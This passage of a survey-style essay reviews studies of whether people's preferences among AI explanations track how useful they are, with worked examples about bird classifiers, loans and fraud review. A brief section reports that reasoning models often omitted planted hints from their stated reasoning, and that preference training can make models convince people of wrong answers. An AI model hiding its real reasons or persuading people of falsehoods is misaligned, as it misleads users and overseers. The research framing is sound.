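The researchers also conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The evidence for this is thin, because the control group did slightly worse than people without maps on two tasks but slightly better on the leaf task. The researchers did not ask participants which maps they liked, so comparing liking with understanding directly requires a different study.

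### Ratings against predictions

Hase and Bansal (*Evaluating Explainable AI*, 2020) collected both. They gathered 2,166 predictions from 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students worked with either a model that judged whether film reviews were positive or one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each condition used one of five kinds of explanation: LIME, Anchor, a similar training example, a series of small edits that would change the output, or a composite of the other four.

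In part of the test, students saw an input, the model's output and an altered version of the input, and predicted the model's output for the altered version. They did this before and after seeing explanations of the original output. They also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system "thought what it did".

One sentence in the test was "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", which the model classified as positive. Anchor's explanation was a single word, "bittersweet", which is short and easy to read but doesn't show what the model would do without that word. The altered version began "A teary film", and the model's output changed to negative. Students made 13 predictions for this item after seeing explanations, and only 7 were correct. None of the methods improved on their earlier guesses.

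For the film reviews, when students rated an explanation one point higher, their chance of predicting the model's output correctly differed by between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. For the income data, the range was −2.6 to +5.3 points. Both intervals include zero, so the study found no sign that people understood the model better when they liked the explanation.

Hase and Bansal point out that this does not rule out a link. These intervals are wide enough to include a strong one. At their upper end, an explanation rated three points higher would go with about 15 percentage points more correct predictions.

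The averages for the five methods are also mixed. LIME received the highest ratings for both models, and for the income model it also raised accuracy the most, by 11 points. But the composite had the second-highest rating for the income model, 5.10, and raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. Explanations by similar example had the lowest rating for that model, 4.20, yet in the test with altered inputs they were the only kind that clearly helped across the two models, raising accuracy by 9.5 points.

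Other studies that asked people to predict a model's output have also had mixed results. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes one in which visual explanations did not help people predict a model's answers to questions about pictures, and another in which explanations of text classifiers did help.

### Helpful maps that no model produced

Pafla and colleagues asked whether explanations help people notice an AI's mistakes. For somebody who relies on an AI, this matters at least as much as being able to predict it. Their 136 participants each read eight short texts, with a question and an answer for each, and decided whether the answer was correct. Half of the answers were wrong. Some groups also saw an explanation with the answer, such as highlighted words in the text or a written reason.

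One question was which title Genghis Khan received after his death. According to the text, it was Khagan, but according to a later passage he was also posthumously declared founder of the Yuan dynasty. The AI answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty", and the highlights included "posthumously declared", so a reader who checks them finds a match for "after his death" next to the wrong answer.

Some of the highlights came from integrated gradients and another attribution method, both applied to the language model BERT. Others came from people who had answered the questions earlier in the study and marked the words that justified their answers. The researchers told all participants that an AI had produced the answers and highlights. Participants rated the human highlights as more helpful than those from either method, and 1.2 points higher on a five-point scale than those from integrated gradients.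 The human highlights could not be faithful to any model, because no model had produced them.

The human highlights did not help participants judge the answers better. With them, 72% of judgments were correct, compared with 81% with integrated gradients and 79% with no highlights. These differences could be due to chance. Participants also found highlights that only marked the answer in the text about as helpful as the human ones, so they may mainly have valued finding the answer quickly.

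People who trusted the AI more judged its answers less accurately (a correlation of −0.38), as did people who gave higher helpfulness ratings (−0.26). These correlations probably depend largely on how often the AI was wrong. Participants accepted 71% of the answers although only half were correct, so more suspicious participants tended to do better. If 95% of the answers had been correct, trusting participants would have scored well.

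The correlations don't show that liking an explanation causes mistakes either, because someone who has already accepted a wrong answer will naturally think the explanation was helpful. The participants also rated explanations one at a time and never compared two kinds. Still, the study is a warning against assuming that an explanation people find more helpful also leaves them better off.

### What readers add to a clear explanation

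A person can misunderstand an explanation even when it is completely faithful. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, explained two simple kinds of model, whose workings anyone can inspect, to 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The models predicted the risk of a chronic disease. Participants saw four kinds of explanation:

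- a bar chart of how important each feature is to the model overall
- a coloured chart of how the prediction changes with two of the features
- a sentence that describes the smallest change that would alter the result
- the model itself, as a diagram or an equation

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained enough information to judge only one of them true or false. For example, the bar chart shows that body mass index matters to the model, but not whether a higher index raises or lowers the predicted risk.

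Participants found the two charts easiest to understand, and they did best on the statements that the charts settled, with 85% correct for the coloured chart and 68% for the bar chart, compared with about half for the sentence and the model itself. But they also read more into the charts than was there. They recognised the limits of the sentence 39% of the time, and those of either chart significantly less often. People who overlooked an explanation's limits were more confident in their answers than people who noticed them, but the difference was statistically significant only for the bar chart and the model itself.

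Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people understand most easily are also the ones they misread most. Their data support this when the charts are compared with the sentence. But the charts were not significantly more misleading than the model itself, which participants found hard to understand. So people can also misread an explanation that they find hard to understand.

A forced choice about clarity would probably favour the charts, since participants rated them easier to understand. That preference would be partly justified, because people did learn more of what the charts show. But the result would not show that people also confidently drew false conclusions from them.

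Nobody in that study tried to mislead the participants, but in 2020 Lakkaraju and Bastani deliberately built explanations that made an unfair model look fair. They found that these explanations could increase people's trust in the model.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model can write fluent, confident explanations, which are easy for readers to like. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) compared explanations by GPT-3 with ones that crowd workers had written for three existing datasets. The explanations in CoS-E and ECQA are for answers to common-sense questions, and those in e-SNLI are for judgments about whether one sentence follows from another. For each dataset, three workers judged each of 250 pairs of explanations and could call a tie.

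To generate explanations with GPT-3, the researchers put examples in its prompt. They first used crowdsourced explanations, then ones they had carefully written themselves.

| Collection | Preferred GPT-3 or the crowd, with the crowd's examples in the prompt | Preferred GPT-3 or the crowd, with the researchers' examples |
|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 45% or 20% | 79% or 7% |
| ECQA | 34% or 53% | 46% or 45% |
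| e-SNLI | 25% or 64% | 41% or 50% |

On CoS-E, better examples raised GPT-3's share by 34 percentage points. The model and the answers it had to explain were the same, so the improvement was in how it wrote explanations.

The researchers gave GPT-3 the correct answer and had it explain why that answer was right, because people in trial runs judged an explanation more harshly if they disagreed with the answer. This made the comparison fairer, but it also meant that GPT-3 had made no decision for the explanation to describe. The results therefore show how well GPT-3 can justify a given answer, but not whether it can report its own reasons.

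When workers rated single explanations, their acceptance of an explanation correlated most with its grammar (0.31), less with how well it supported the answer (0.22), and barely with whether it added new information (0.05). The correlation with support means workers weren't judging style alone. An explanation could also win a comparison without being good. All three workers accepted only 46% of GPT-3's explanations for the common-sense questions and 32% for the sentence pairs, even with the researchers' examples.

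*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposes a test called counterfactual simulatability, which does involve the model's own behaviour. A person reads a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and infers how the model would answer related questions. Suppose a model answers that sparrows can fly, with the explanation that all birds can fly. The reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, however sensible it sounded.

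Let $M(x')$ be the model's answer to a new question $x'$, and $h(x')$ the answer that the reader expects, with $h(x') = \bot$ if the explanation gives the reader no basis for a guess. The precision of the explanation is

$$P\big(h(x') = M(x') \mid h(x') \neq \bot\big)$$

or the share of the reader's expectations that turn out to be right. A second measure, generality, concerns how wide a range of new questions the explanation covers. An explanation that only repeats that sparrows can fly may be perfectly precise, but it has little generality. When the researchers tested GPT-4 and other language models, precision was low, and it did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations.

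Later models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which may look like a direct record of how they got there. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested this by planting hints to the answer in multiple-choice questions. In cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The researchers knew about the hints because they had planted them. Judges in a forced choice lack such independent knowledge, and someone who read only the reasoning could easily have found it convincing.

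Developers also train language models on human preferences, so a model can end up being trained to sound plausible. Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that this training can make a model better at convincing people that wrong answers are right without making it better at the task. A developer who trained a model to win forced-choice comparisons of explanations would run the same risk.

### How firm is a stated preference?

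All of this assumes that people know which explanation they prefer, which choice-blindness experiments give reason to doubt. In these experiments, the experimenter secretly replaces the option a participant chose with another and asks why they chose it. When the options were photographs of faces, participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and often gave detailed reasons for a choice they had not made.

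In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with chatbot replies. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of replies and picked the better one in each pair. For ten of the pairs, they then saw a second page with one reply labeled as their choice and were asked why it was better. In four of those ten cases, the reply shown was the one they had rejected. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%.

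One participant chose a reply that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star by connecting the name with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other reply, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised that reply for its "specific and accurate information".

In 42 cases, as in this example, the participant's reasons fitted the swapped reply. More often, in 69 cases, they fitted the reply that the participant had really chosen, although it was no longer on the screen. Most of the rest were too vague to assign to either. Many participants apparently remembered what they had liked and didn't notice, or didn't mention, that the text had changed. This is evidence that some of the original preferences were real.

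The study also had participants choose between chatbot replies rather than explanations. A chatbot reply is longer than a saliency map, and a swapped map might be easier to spot. Language models sorted the participants' reasons into categories, and people checked the results. Most importantly, a person can overlook a swap and still make the same choice a week later. Wu did not ask participants to compare the same pairs again, which would have tested directly whether their preferences were stable.

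A win rate can still be useful when individual choices are unstable. If each person has a 60% chance of picking A and often changes their mind, a large study will still find about 60% for A, and so will a repeat. Barua and colleagues' results closely match those of the earlier study, which suggests that averages can be quite stable.

Choice blindness casts more doubt on the reasons participants give. Wu describes a 1977 experiment in which people chose the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings almost four times as often as the leftmost, but none of them mentioned position. Researchers who want to know why participants preferred a map should therefore be careful with written comments. The participants who said they liked ShapBPT's maps because they were crisp may have been right, but their comments are weak evidence of why they liked the maps.

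### Where plausibility is the point

One could reply that critics of forced choice ask it to measure the wrong thing. An explanation has to be useful to its reader. A printout of all of a network's weights would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it. A faithful explanation also does no good if a doctor finds it absurd and ignores it. Researchers can't calculate with a formula whether people will read an explanation and take it seriously, but a preference test comes close to measuring this directly.

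This reply is right for some purposes. A student using a tutoring program wants to learn why an answer is correct, and it hardly matters whether the explanation also describes how the program reached that answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues' comparison suits this purpose well, because their workers judged explanations of answers known to be correct. The explanation still has to be accurate about the subject, so the judges need to know the subject well enough to notice errors.

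Preference is also a reasonable guide when two explanations contain the same information. For example, a designer might show the same SHAP scores as a bar chart or as a sentence. Both are equally faithful, so choosing the version people prefer doesn't make the explanation less accurate. People may still misread that version, as Xuan and colleagues' participants did with accurate charts, but the designer can test for that separately.

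The reply is weakest when people act on an explanation because they believe it describes the model. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode, but the bank's letter gives a short employment history as the reason. The applicant may find this reasonable, stay in the same job for two more years, reapply and be refused again. If the bank had given the postcode as the reason, the applicant would probably have liked the explanation less but would have known what to challenge.

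## Why might a result obtained without context fail in a specific application?

Suppose the bird team had recruited suitable judges, and that their choices measured something users need. Method A's win would still come from one particular set of circumstances. People with nothing else to do compared two maps on a screen, for no stated purpose, and lost nothing if they chose badly. The team wants to draw a conclusion about quite different circumstances, such as an ornithologist checking several hundred photographs before lunch. Written out, the inference looks like this:

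1. In the experiment, people chose A over B.
2. The application's users want the same thing from an explanation as the participants did.
3. They see similar inputs, and the model makes similar errors on them.
4. They have about as much time, and pay about as much attention to the explanation.
5. They view explanations in the same way.
6. Errors have similar costs for them.
7. Therefore, A will serve this application better than B.

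These conditions are stricter than necessary. Let $U_A(c)$ be how useful A is on average in circumstances $c$, and define $U_B(c)$ similarly for B. The result carries over as long as $U_A(c) - U_B(c)$ has the same sign in the application as in the experiment. For example, a time limit that makes both explanations 20% less useful leaves A ahead. Listing differences between the experiment and the workplace therefore doesn't show that the result won't transfer, unless at least one of them helps one explanation more than the other.

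### What the user wants to know

Doshi-Velez and Kim list four features of a task that may determine which explanations suit it: the user's expertise, the scope of the question, what the problem's specification leaves out, and the time available. They present these as hypotheses and say the list is incomplete.

A question can be local, such as why a bank rejected one loan application, or global, such as which features govern the formation of galaxies. In the bird study, participants answered a local question about each photograph, and a walker with a bird app would ask the same one. But an engineer may want to know whether the classifier generally relies on garden feeders, and would have to look through hundreds of maps to find out. A method that marks feeders consistently would help the engineer more than one that draws a beautiful outline around each bird.

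Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need explanations because the formal statement of a problem is incomplete. In one of their examples, a clinical system is designed to control cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will keep to the treatment. A doctor who worries about this needs to see what the recommended treatment requires of the patient. In a comparison, people might choose an explanation of how the drug lowers cholesterol as the clearer one, even though it doesn't address the doctor's worry.

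The gap can also vary in seriousness. Some people are curious about how self-driving cars make decisions, while an engineer may have to check a list of sensor readings that could send a car off the road. Participants asked only "Which explanation is clearer?" have to supply their own purpose, which for most is probably closer to curiosity.

### Different photographs and different mistakes

A win rate is an average over the photographs in the experiment. If a share $e$ of the labels are wrong, A's overall share of the choices is

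$$p = (1-e)\,p_{\text{correct}} + e\,p_{\text{wrong}}$$

In the bird study, 4 of the 20 labels were wrong. Suppose A received 576 of the 960 choices for correct labels (60%) and 84 of the 240 for wrong ones (35%), which adds up to its 660 choices, or 55% overall. Now suppose an app shows a map only when the classifier is unsure, and 60% of those labels are wrong. People with the same preferences would choose A only 45% of the time, so they would favor B, even without considering whether the maps were useful.

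The pictures in the application may also differ from those in the experiment. Some attribution methods, such as ShapBPT, follow the boundaries between colours, which works well for a cardinal photographed in daylight. A nest camera's pictures are grainy and grey at night, so the same method may have few boundaries to follow.

### Time and optional reading

A nurse at a bedside or an operator in a running plant has to understand an explanation quickly, while a scientist looking for patterns in a large biological dataset may be willing to spend hours on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that bedside care is closer in this respect to social media moderation than to science, because a moderator also has to decide about one case in a short time.

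Participants in a forced-choice experiment usually have no time limit, although many choose quickly anyway. A bigger difference from real applications is that participants have to look at both explanations to do the task properly. A content moderator has to judge a post while others wait in the queue, and can safely ignore the explanation on most days.

Suppose explanation A is a careful paragraph about why the model flagged a post, and explanation B highlights two words in the post. Participants who read both may well prefer A. The moderator may read the two highlighted words but skip the paragraph. If users read an explanation in a share $r$ of cases, and it improves their decisions by an amount $g$ when they do, its average benefit is roughly $r \times g$. The experiment effectively sets $r$ to 1 for both explanations, so participants can choose A for its larger $g$ even if B would help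 moderators more at work.

A preference may also be evidence about $r$, because people are probably more willing to read explanations they like. But participants in the experiment don't know how tired of the explanations they would be after two hundred posts.

How information is displayed can affect people's behavior even when the information itself stays the same. In a field experiment by Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), demand fell by 8% when price tags showed the price including tax, although the tax had not changed. An experiment that puts an explanation in the middle of the screen makes it similarly prominent, but a busy interface may not.

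### One explanation at a time

The bird team's participants judged explanations side by side, while most users judge one alone. Psychologists call these joint and separate evaluation, and people's preferences can reverse between the two.

Christopher Hsee demonstrated this in 1996 with two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary, about $27 against $19. People who saw only one offered more if it was the smaller dictionary, about $24 against $20.

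Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. When people can compare the dictionary with a second one, the number of entries affects their judgment much more.

Some attributes of an explanation are easy to judge only by comparison, while others are easy to judge alone. Suppose the caption under map A says that the coloured regions account for 80% of the classifier's score, the caption under map B says 60%, and A's colours are slightly garish. A user who sees both maps can tell that A has the better percentage. A user who sees only B has no reason to find 60% low, and a user who sees only A may mainly notice the colours.

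Joint evaluation may still be the better way to judge which option is better. The larger dictionary was probably the better buy, and only the people who saw both could tell. Similarly, if the 80% figure makes A more useful, participants who compare the maps may recognise this when users who see only one would not. But the comparison is a poor guide to how users will react to a single map.

Koesten, Dimmery and colleagues (2023) come close to testing this with charts in *Subjective visualization experiences*. They made simple bar charts of invented weather data, in blue or grey, with vertical or horizontal bars, and with or without a source note. In one study, 86 students rated charts one at a time on a five-point scale. In another, 127 students chose between two charts.

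| | Effect on trustworthiness when rating single charts | Effect when choosing between two |
|---|---|---|
| Note of the source | More than half a point | Small, and detectable only when the charts were otherwise identical |
| Vertical bars | About a fifth of a point | Large |
| Blue instead of grey | 0.1 to 0.2 points | Large |

The source was the most important of the three factors for trust in the ratings, but the chart's appearance mattered more in the choices, even though the direction of the bars has no bearing on whether the data are true. In a third study, one interviewed student trusted a vertical chart without a source more than a horizontal chart with one, because the vertical chart looked more professional.

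Besides showing different numbers of charts at once, the two designs used different students, who rated charts in one and chose between them in the other. The students who rated single charts saw eight in a row, so they could still compare them from memory. Koesten and colleagues warn against comparing the sizes of the effects directly. Still, the change in order is hard to dismiss, and it matches the earlier concern that side-by-side choice draws attention to the most visible difference.

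### What the experiment leaves out

A forced-choice experiment also limits what people can take into account. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (Fu and Li, 2024) models the consequences for conjoint experiments. These experiments present options that vary in several attributes at once, such as political candidates who differ in age, gender and education, and use people's choices to estimate how much each attribute matters.

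In the model, a person values an option by adding up its attributes with weights that sum to 1:

$$V = \sum_{k} \alpha_k u_k$$

Here $u_k$ is how good the option is on attribute $k$ and $\alpha_k$ is how much the person cares about it. If the experiment shows only some of the attributes that matter in real life, people spread their whole attention over those. The weights of the attributes on display must again sum to 1, so each grows by the factor

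$$\delta = \frac{1}{\text{sum of the real-life weights of the attributes shown}}$$

Suppose an ornithologist at work gives a weight of 0.1 to a map's sharpness, 0.3 to the region it marks, 0.4 to how well it fits with other evidence such as a recorded song, and 0.2 to how quickly it loads. The experiment shows only sharpness and region. Their weights add up to 0.4, so $\delta$ is 2.5, and sharpness has a weight of 0.25 in the experiment instead of 0.1.

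This inflation can't change the winner by itself, because it multiplies the weights of sharpness and region by the same factor. The winner changes only if there is another cause, such as an omitted attribute that favours B. If A is one point better on sharpness, one point worse on loading time and otherwise equal, it leads by 0.25 in the experiment, which omits loading time. At work it trails by 0.1, because it gains 0.1 for sharpness and loses 0.2 for loading time.

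In the model, the inflation is just as large when people evaluate a single option, so it doesn't come from showing options in pairs either. Fu and Li add a second mechanism, salience, which depends on what people see together. People give extra weight to the attribute on which an option differs most from the average of the options on display. If A is much sharper than B and marks an only slightly worse region, sharpness counts for more than it would if the maps were about equally sharp. In the model, salience can reverse the direction of an effect.

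The evidence for inflation is reasonably good. Across 67 experiments on the choice of political candidates, the estimated effect of a candidate's gender was smaller when the experiment described more attributes. Fu and Li then ran their own experiment with 1,200 Americans, and the estimate again fell, from 0.15 with two attributes to 0.03 with six.

The evidence for reversals is weaker. In the same experiment, the estimate was −0.08 with eight attributes and −0.02 with ten, but Fu and Li say chance may have affected the result for eight. They also reanalysed a study of hotel rooms with between 4 and 22 attributes. The effects of the view and the internet connection were stable, while those of minor attributes, such as the pillow and the closet, changed direction as the number of attributes grew. However, few of the estimates for the minor attributes were statistically significant. If the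 same pattern applies to explanations, a large advantage on something users care about should be more likely to persist in a new setting than a small one.

### What a mistake costs

Every choice in a forced-choice experiment counts the same, and no choice has consequences. In an application, a user can accept a wrong output or reject a correct one, and the two mistakes are rarely equally serious.

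Suppose 10 of 100 photographs are labelled with the wrong species. A's maps reassure users, so they reject few labels. B's maps make users more suspicious.

| | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels accepted | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Correct labels rejected | 2 of 90 | 12 of 90 |
| Total cost if both mistakes cost 1 | 8 | 15 |
| Total cost if accepting a wrong label costs 10 | 62 | 42 |

A is better for a hobby app, but B is better for a survey that decides whether a builder may clear a wood, because missing a protected species is far worse than taking a second look at a common one. Users behave the same way in both cases, so even a perfect measure of their behaviour wouldn't settle which explanation to use until someone stated how serious each kind of error is.

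### Studies that changed the context

In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) tested directly whether people prefer different explanations in different situations. They used forced choices between two explanations of an algorithm's decision. In their first study, 216 Mechanical Turk workers each made six choices about online adverts and six about refused loans. In the second, 960 workers each made six choices about either a small loan for a laptop or a mortgage, which a bank had either granted or refused.

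The explanations differed in three ways. Some ranked the features that contributed to the decision, while others were counterfactual, describing what would have led to a different decision. They cited either three or six features. The features were either specific, such as a visit to "basketballnews.com", or general, such as an interest in sports websites.

Ramon and colleagues estimated how much each property added to an explanation's appeal. For an average respondent and two explanations that are otherwise equal, their estimates imply these probabilities, by the same formula as in the Bradley-Terry model:

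| Decision | Chooses a counterfactual over a ranking of supporting features | Chooses specific over general features |
|---|---|---|
| Advert shown | 23% | 41% |
| Loan refused (first study) | 54% | 66% |
| Laptop loan granted | 28% | 73% |
| Mortgage granted | 20% | 72% |
| Laptop loan refused | 45% | 73% |
| Mortgage refused | 51% | 79% |

Participants' preference for specific or general features reversed between adverts and loans, and both differences were statistically clear. An experimenter who had tested only adverts would have recommended the less popular kind of explanation to a bank. Counterfactual explanations were unpopular for adverts and granted loans. They were as popular as the rankings only for refused loans, when knowing what to change can be useful to the applicant.

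Other preferences barely changed. People preferred six features to three in every situation, although the difference was not significant for refused laptop loans. The amount of money at stake also made little difference, even though a mortgage is about a hundred times larger than a laptop loan. So changing the context doesn't change every ranking, and it would have been hard to guess in advance which ones it would change.

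Adverts and loans differ in many ways, and the study can't show which difference caused the reversal. Ramon and colleagues suggest that people think in more general terms early in a purchase, when they see an advert, than after they have applied for a loan. The respondents also chose on behalf of a fictional person, since not every scenario applied to them, and none had actually been refused the loan.

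Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, found a similar pattern with more situations. Each of 698 people read one of six scenarios, about a refused loan, a traffic delay, a good or bad medical result, or a good or bad film recommendation. They ranked six written explanations of the decision. Overall, people preferred a complete explanation that listed all the causes. But those who read about the refused loan preferred a counterfactual and a comparison with a customer whose loan the bank had approved. Those who read about the traffic delay ranked a comparison with the driver's usual journey about as highly as the complete explanation.

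Participants' comments suggest that the loan result was partly due to the content of these particular explanations. According to the counterfactual, an unemployed applicant would have needed a job and a higher income, and many participants already believed that these were the factors that mattered. A counterfactual about a less obvious feature might not have done as well.

The participants also said they would be more motivated to look into the decision for the loan and the bad medical result than for films, and those in the traffic scenario saw less opportunity to weigh their options. These answers fit the argument about time and attention, but only indirectly, because everyone had to read all six explanations, even if they might not have done so in a car.

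Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of Context on Users' Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions*, varied what users expected and what they wanted to achieve. A decision tree reaches its output through a series of questions about the input, so a basic explanation can list the answers. In the first experiment, 83 people compared such explanations with longer ones that also addressed what was likely to surprise the user. For example, children with good childcare at home usually went on a nursery's waiting list, but the model gave one such child a priority place because the parents' jobs were demanding. People valued the longer explanations most when the model's output differed from their own guess. An experiment that mostly used outputs people expected would therefore understate the advantage of the longer explanations.

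In the second experiment, 89 people imagined being a patient with a predicted risk of heart disease. Their goal was to understand the prediction, change it, or keep it as it was, and they selected follow-up questions for the system to answer. Maruf and colleagues found enough differences between the goals to recommend tailoring explanations to them. Yet for all three goals, the most popular question was which changes would lead to a different prediction. This gives some hope that one kind of explanation can serve several purposes. However, each goal was paired with a different imaginary patient, so the differences between goals may partly reflect differences between patients.

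These studies recorded only people's opinions, but they show that stating a context can change which explanation wins a comparison. This is a problem for an experiment that states no context.

### When choices in a survey matched real votes

The best evidence in favour of paired comparisons comes from Switzerland, where some municipalities used to decide by secret ballot whether to naturalise individual immigrants. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant. In 2015, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto compared the results of these votes with a survey experiment in which people from the same population judged invented applicants with the same kinds of attributes. Of the survey designs they tried, the one that showed two applicants side by side came closest to the real votes, and those that showed one at a time did worse. On average, the closest design's estimates of how much each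 attribute mattered were within about two percentage points of the estimates from the votes.

The voters had decided about each applicant separately, yet the paired design predicted their behaviour better than the single one did. This counts against the view that side-by-side comparison must distort people's judgment. Perhaps comparing makes people read more carefully, and this matters more than the artificial contrast. The same could be true when people compare explanations.

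Several features of the Swiss study made a match more likely, though. Fu and Li suggest that it succeeded because the survey showed people almost exactly the attributes that voters considered. The researchers could copy these from the leaflet, but no comparable list exists of what an ornithologist considers at work. The survey also told people what they were deciding and for whom, so the result supports comparing options in pairs but not leaving out the context. The most accurate design also let respondents accept or reject both applicants, and the researchers tested a forced choice separately.

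Votes and survey answers both express preferences, but catching errors and making better decisions do not. The closest equivalent of the Swiss result would be a finding that a forced-choice experiment predicts which explanation users select from a settings menu. That seems quite plausible, and it might be enough for a company that wants users to keep its explanations switched on.

Survey answers don't always match behaviour, even in politics. Fu and Li cite research from Brazil in which people punished corrupt politicians in a survey experiment but did nothing when they received the same kind of information about their own mayor. Voters may have had other reasons to support their mayor that the survey left out.

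### A wins the comparison and B wins in use

A sound preference can still lead to the wrong decision, as an invented example shows. Suppose the bird team has two new kinds of map, both of which describe the classifier accurately. Map A marks every region that contributed to the label, while Map B marks only the most important one. Lay participants compare the maps without a time limit and choose A in 720 of 1,200 trials (60%) because it gives them more information.

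The team gives the maps to ornithologists who check labels for a bird count. They see one map at a time and have about six seconds per photograph. Map B takes two seconds to read and map A takes seven, so they read B for 80% of the photographs but A for only 30%, usually when a label already looks odd.

Of 1,000 photographs, 100 have a wrong label. An ornithologist notices 40% of these errors without reading a map, 60% when reading map B, and 70% when reading map A.

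| For the 100 wrong labels | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Maps read | 30 | 80 |
| Errors caught after reading the map | 21 | 48 |
| Errors caught without reading it | 28 | 8 |
| All errors caught | 49 | 56 |

The ornithologists catch seven more errors with B. If they reject the same number of correct labels with either map, B is the better choice for the count. The participants in the experiment were still right about A, which helps more when somebody reads it.

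A different workplace could reverse the result again. With A, the ornithologists catch 40 errors plus 0.3 for each wrong label whose map they read, so they would catch more than the 56 they catch with B if they read at least 54 of the 100 maps. They might read that many if they had a few more seconds per photograph. The team can't tell from the 1,200 choices how many maps the ornithologists would read, because the participants had to look at every map.

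## What happened when explanations were tested on real tasks?

The bird example compared an experiment with real work. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) made a similar comparison with real people in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. Their two online experiments used the same 24 photographs of plates of food and nearly the same explanations. In one experiment, participants predicted an AI's answers, so the explanations were central to the task. In the other, participants saw the AI's advice but made their own decisions, and they could ignore the explanations.

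### Predicting an AI and deciding for oneself

The AI had to say whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on a plate. One version explained its answer by showing four other plates that it treated as similar. Another listed the main ingredients it had recognised. The researchers simulated both versions instead of using a real model, and they made each version wrong a quarter of the time. An attentive participant could often see what had gone wrong. For example, one list named avocados and bacon when the plate held apples and beets.

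In the prediction experiment, 183 Mechanical Turk workers saw the true fat content of each plate and an explanation, and predicted the AI's decision. In the decision experiment, 65 workers saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation and judged the fat content for themselves. Workers in both experiments used each of the two versions of the AI for 12 plates, then chose between them.

| | Predicting the AI's answer | Making one's own decision |
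|---|---|---|
| Preferred the AI that gave examples | 62% | 37% |
| Trusted the AI that gave examples more | 58% | 35% |
| Accuracy over all plates | 64% with either AI | 74%, with no significant difference between the AIs |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, with examples | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

The preference reversed when the task changed. The gap between 62% and 37% is about 3.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the researchers got the same main results when they repeated both experiments. But the two groups also differed in other ways, such as pay, which was $2 for the prediction task and $5 for the decision task.

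In the decision experiment, people also preferred the AI that showed ingredient lists, even though they overruled fewer than half of its wrong recommendations, compared with nearly two-thirds when the AI showed examples. When the AI was right, people were slightly more accurate with the lists (81% versus 78%), but that difference could easily be chance. If both differences are real, examples are the better choice for an AI that is wrong more than about one time in six, and lists are better for a more reliable one.

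Other groups in the decision experiment worked without explanations. People with no AI were 46% accurate, and people who saw only the AI's recommendations were 68% accurate, so the explanations helped. But accepting every recommendation would have given an accuracy of about 75%, slightly higher than people achieved with the explanations.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't rely on simplified tasks or on people's preferences. Their data support this, but they don't discuss one complication. The people who predicted the AI's answers preferred the examples, which were also the explanations that helped people doing the real task catch errors. A designer who followed the preference from the simplified task would therefore have chosen the safer explanation. With only two options, this would happen half the time by chance, so it is weak evidence for simplified tasks. Still,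 the simplified task didn't favour the wrong explanation in this study. The people who preferred the less helpful explanation were doing the real task.

### Mental effort

Buçinca and colleagues think the preference reversed because people avoid mental effort when they can. To predict an AI's decision from a list of ingredients, a person has to estimate how fatty each ingredient is and combine those estimates. Participants in the prediction experiment did rate the lists as slightly more demanding (2.94 against 2.79 on a five-point scale). People who have to do this work prefer the easier explanation, but those making their own decisions can glance at the list, think it looks competent, and accept the recommendation. They then like the AI with the lists better and miss more of its errors.

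The researchers also had 11 people, mostly graduate students, do the decision task in person while thinking aloud. One participant felt that the similar pictures meant the AI "had data backing it up". Another reasoned that an AI that could recognise steak probably knew more about its fat content than they did.

The researchers had expected the same preferences as in the decision experiment, but 8 of the 11 participants preferred the examples and 10 found them easier to understand. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made people think harder about the explanations, as the prediction task had. This fits their account, but with so few people an 8 to 3 split could happen by chance, and graduate students may differ from crowd workers. The study also counts against part of the main result, because these participants agreed with wrong recommendations more often when the recommendations came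 with examples. Some didn't notice that the plate in question differed from the four similar ones.

Later work gives the account some support. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and two colleagues on designs that make people think before they accept an AI's advice. People gave the least favourable ratings to the design that helped them most.

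Unlike people in a context-free study, participants in the food experiments chose between the two AIs after using both, and they knew what the AIs were for. Context-free choices would probably not predict performance better than the choices of people with experience of the task, but the food experiments didn't test this, and they didn't involve experts.

### Three fraud analysts

One test involved professional fraud analysts. A large online retailer uses a model to score each order's risk of fraud. The system approves low-scoring orders, rejects high-scoring ones, and sends most of the uncertain ones to human analysts, who look at addresses, purchase history and other details.

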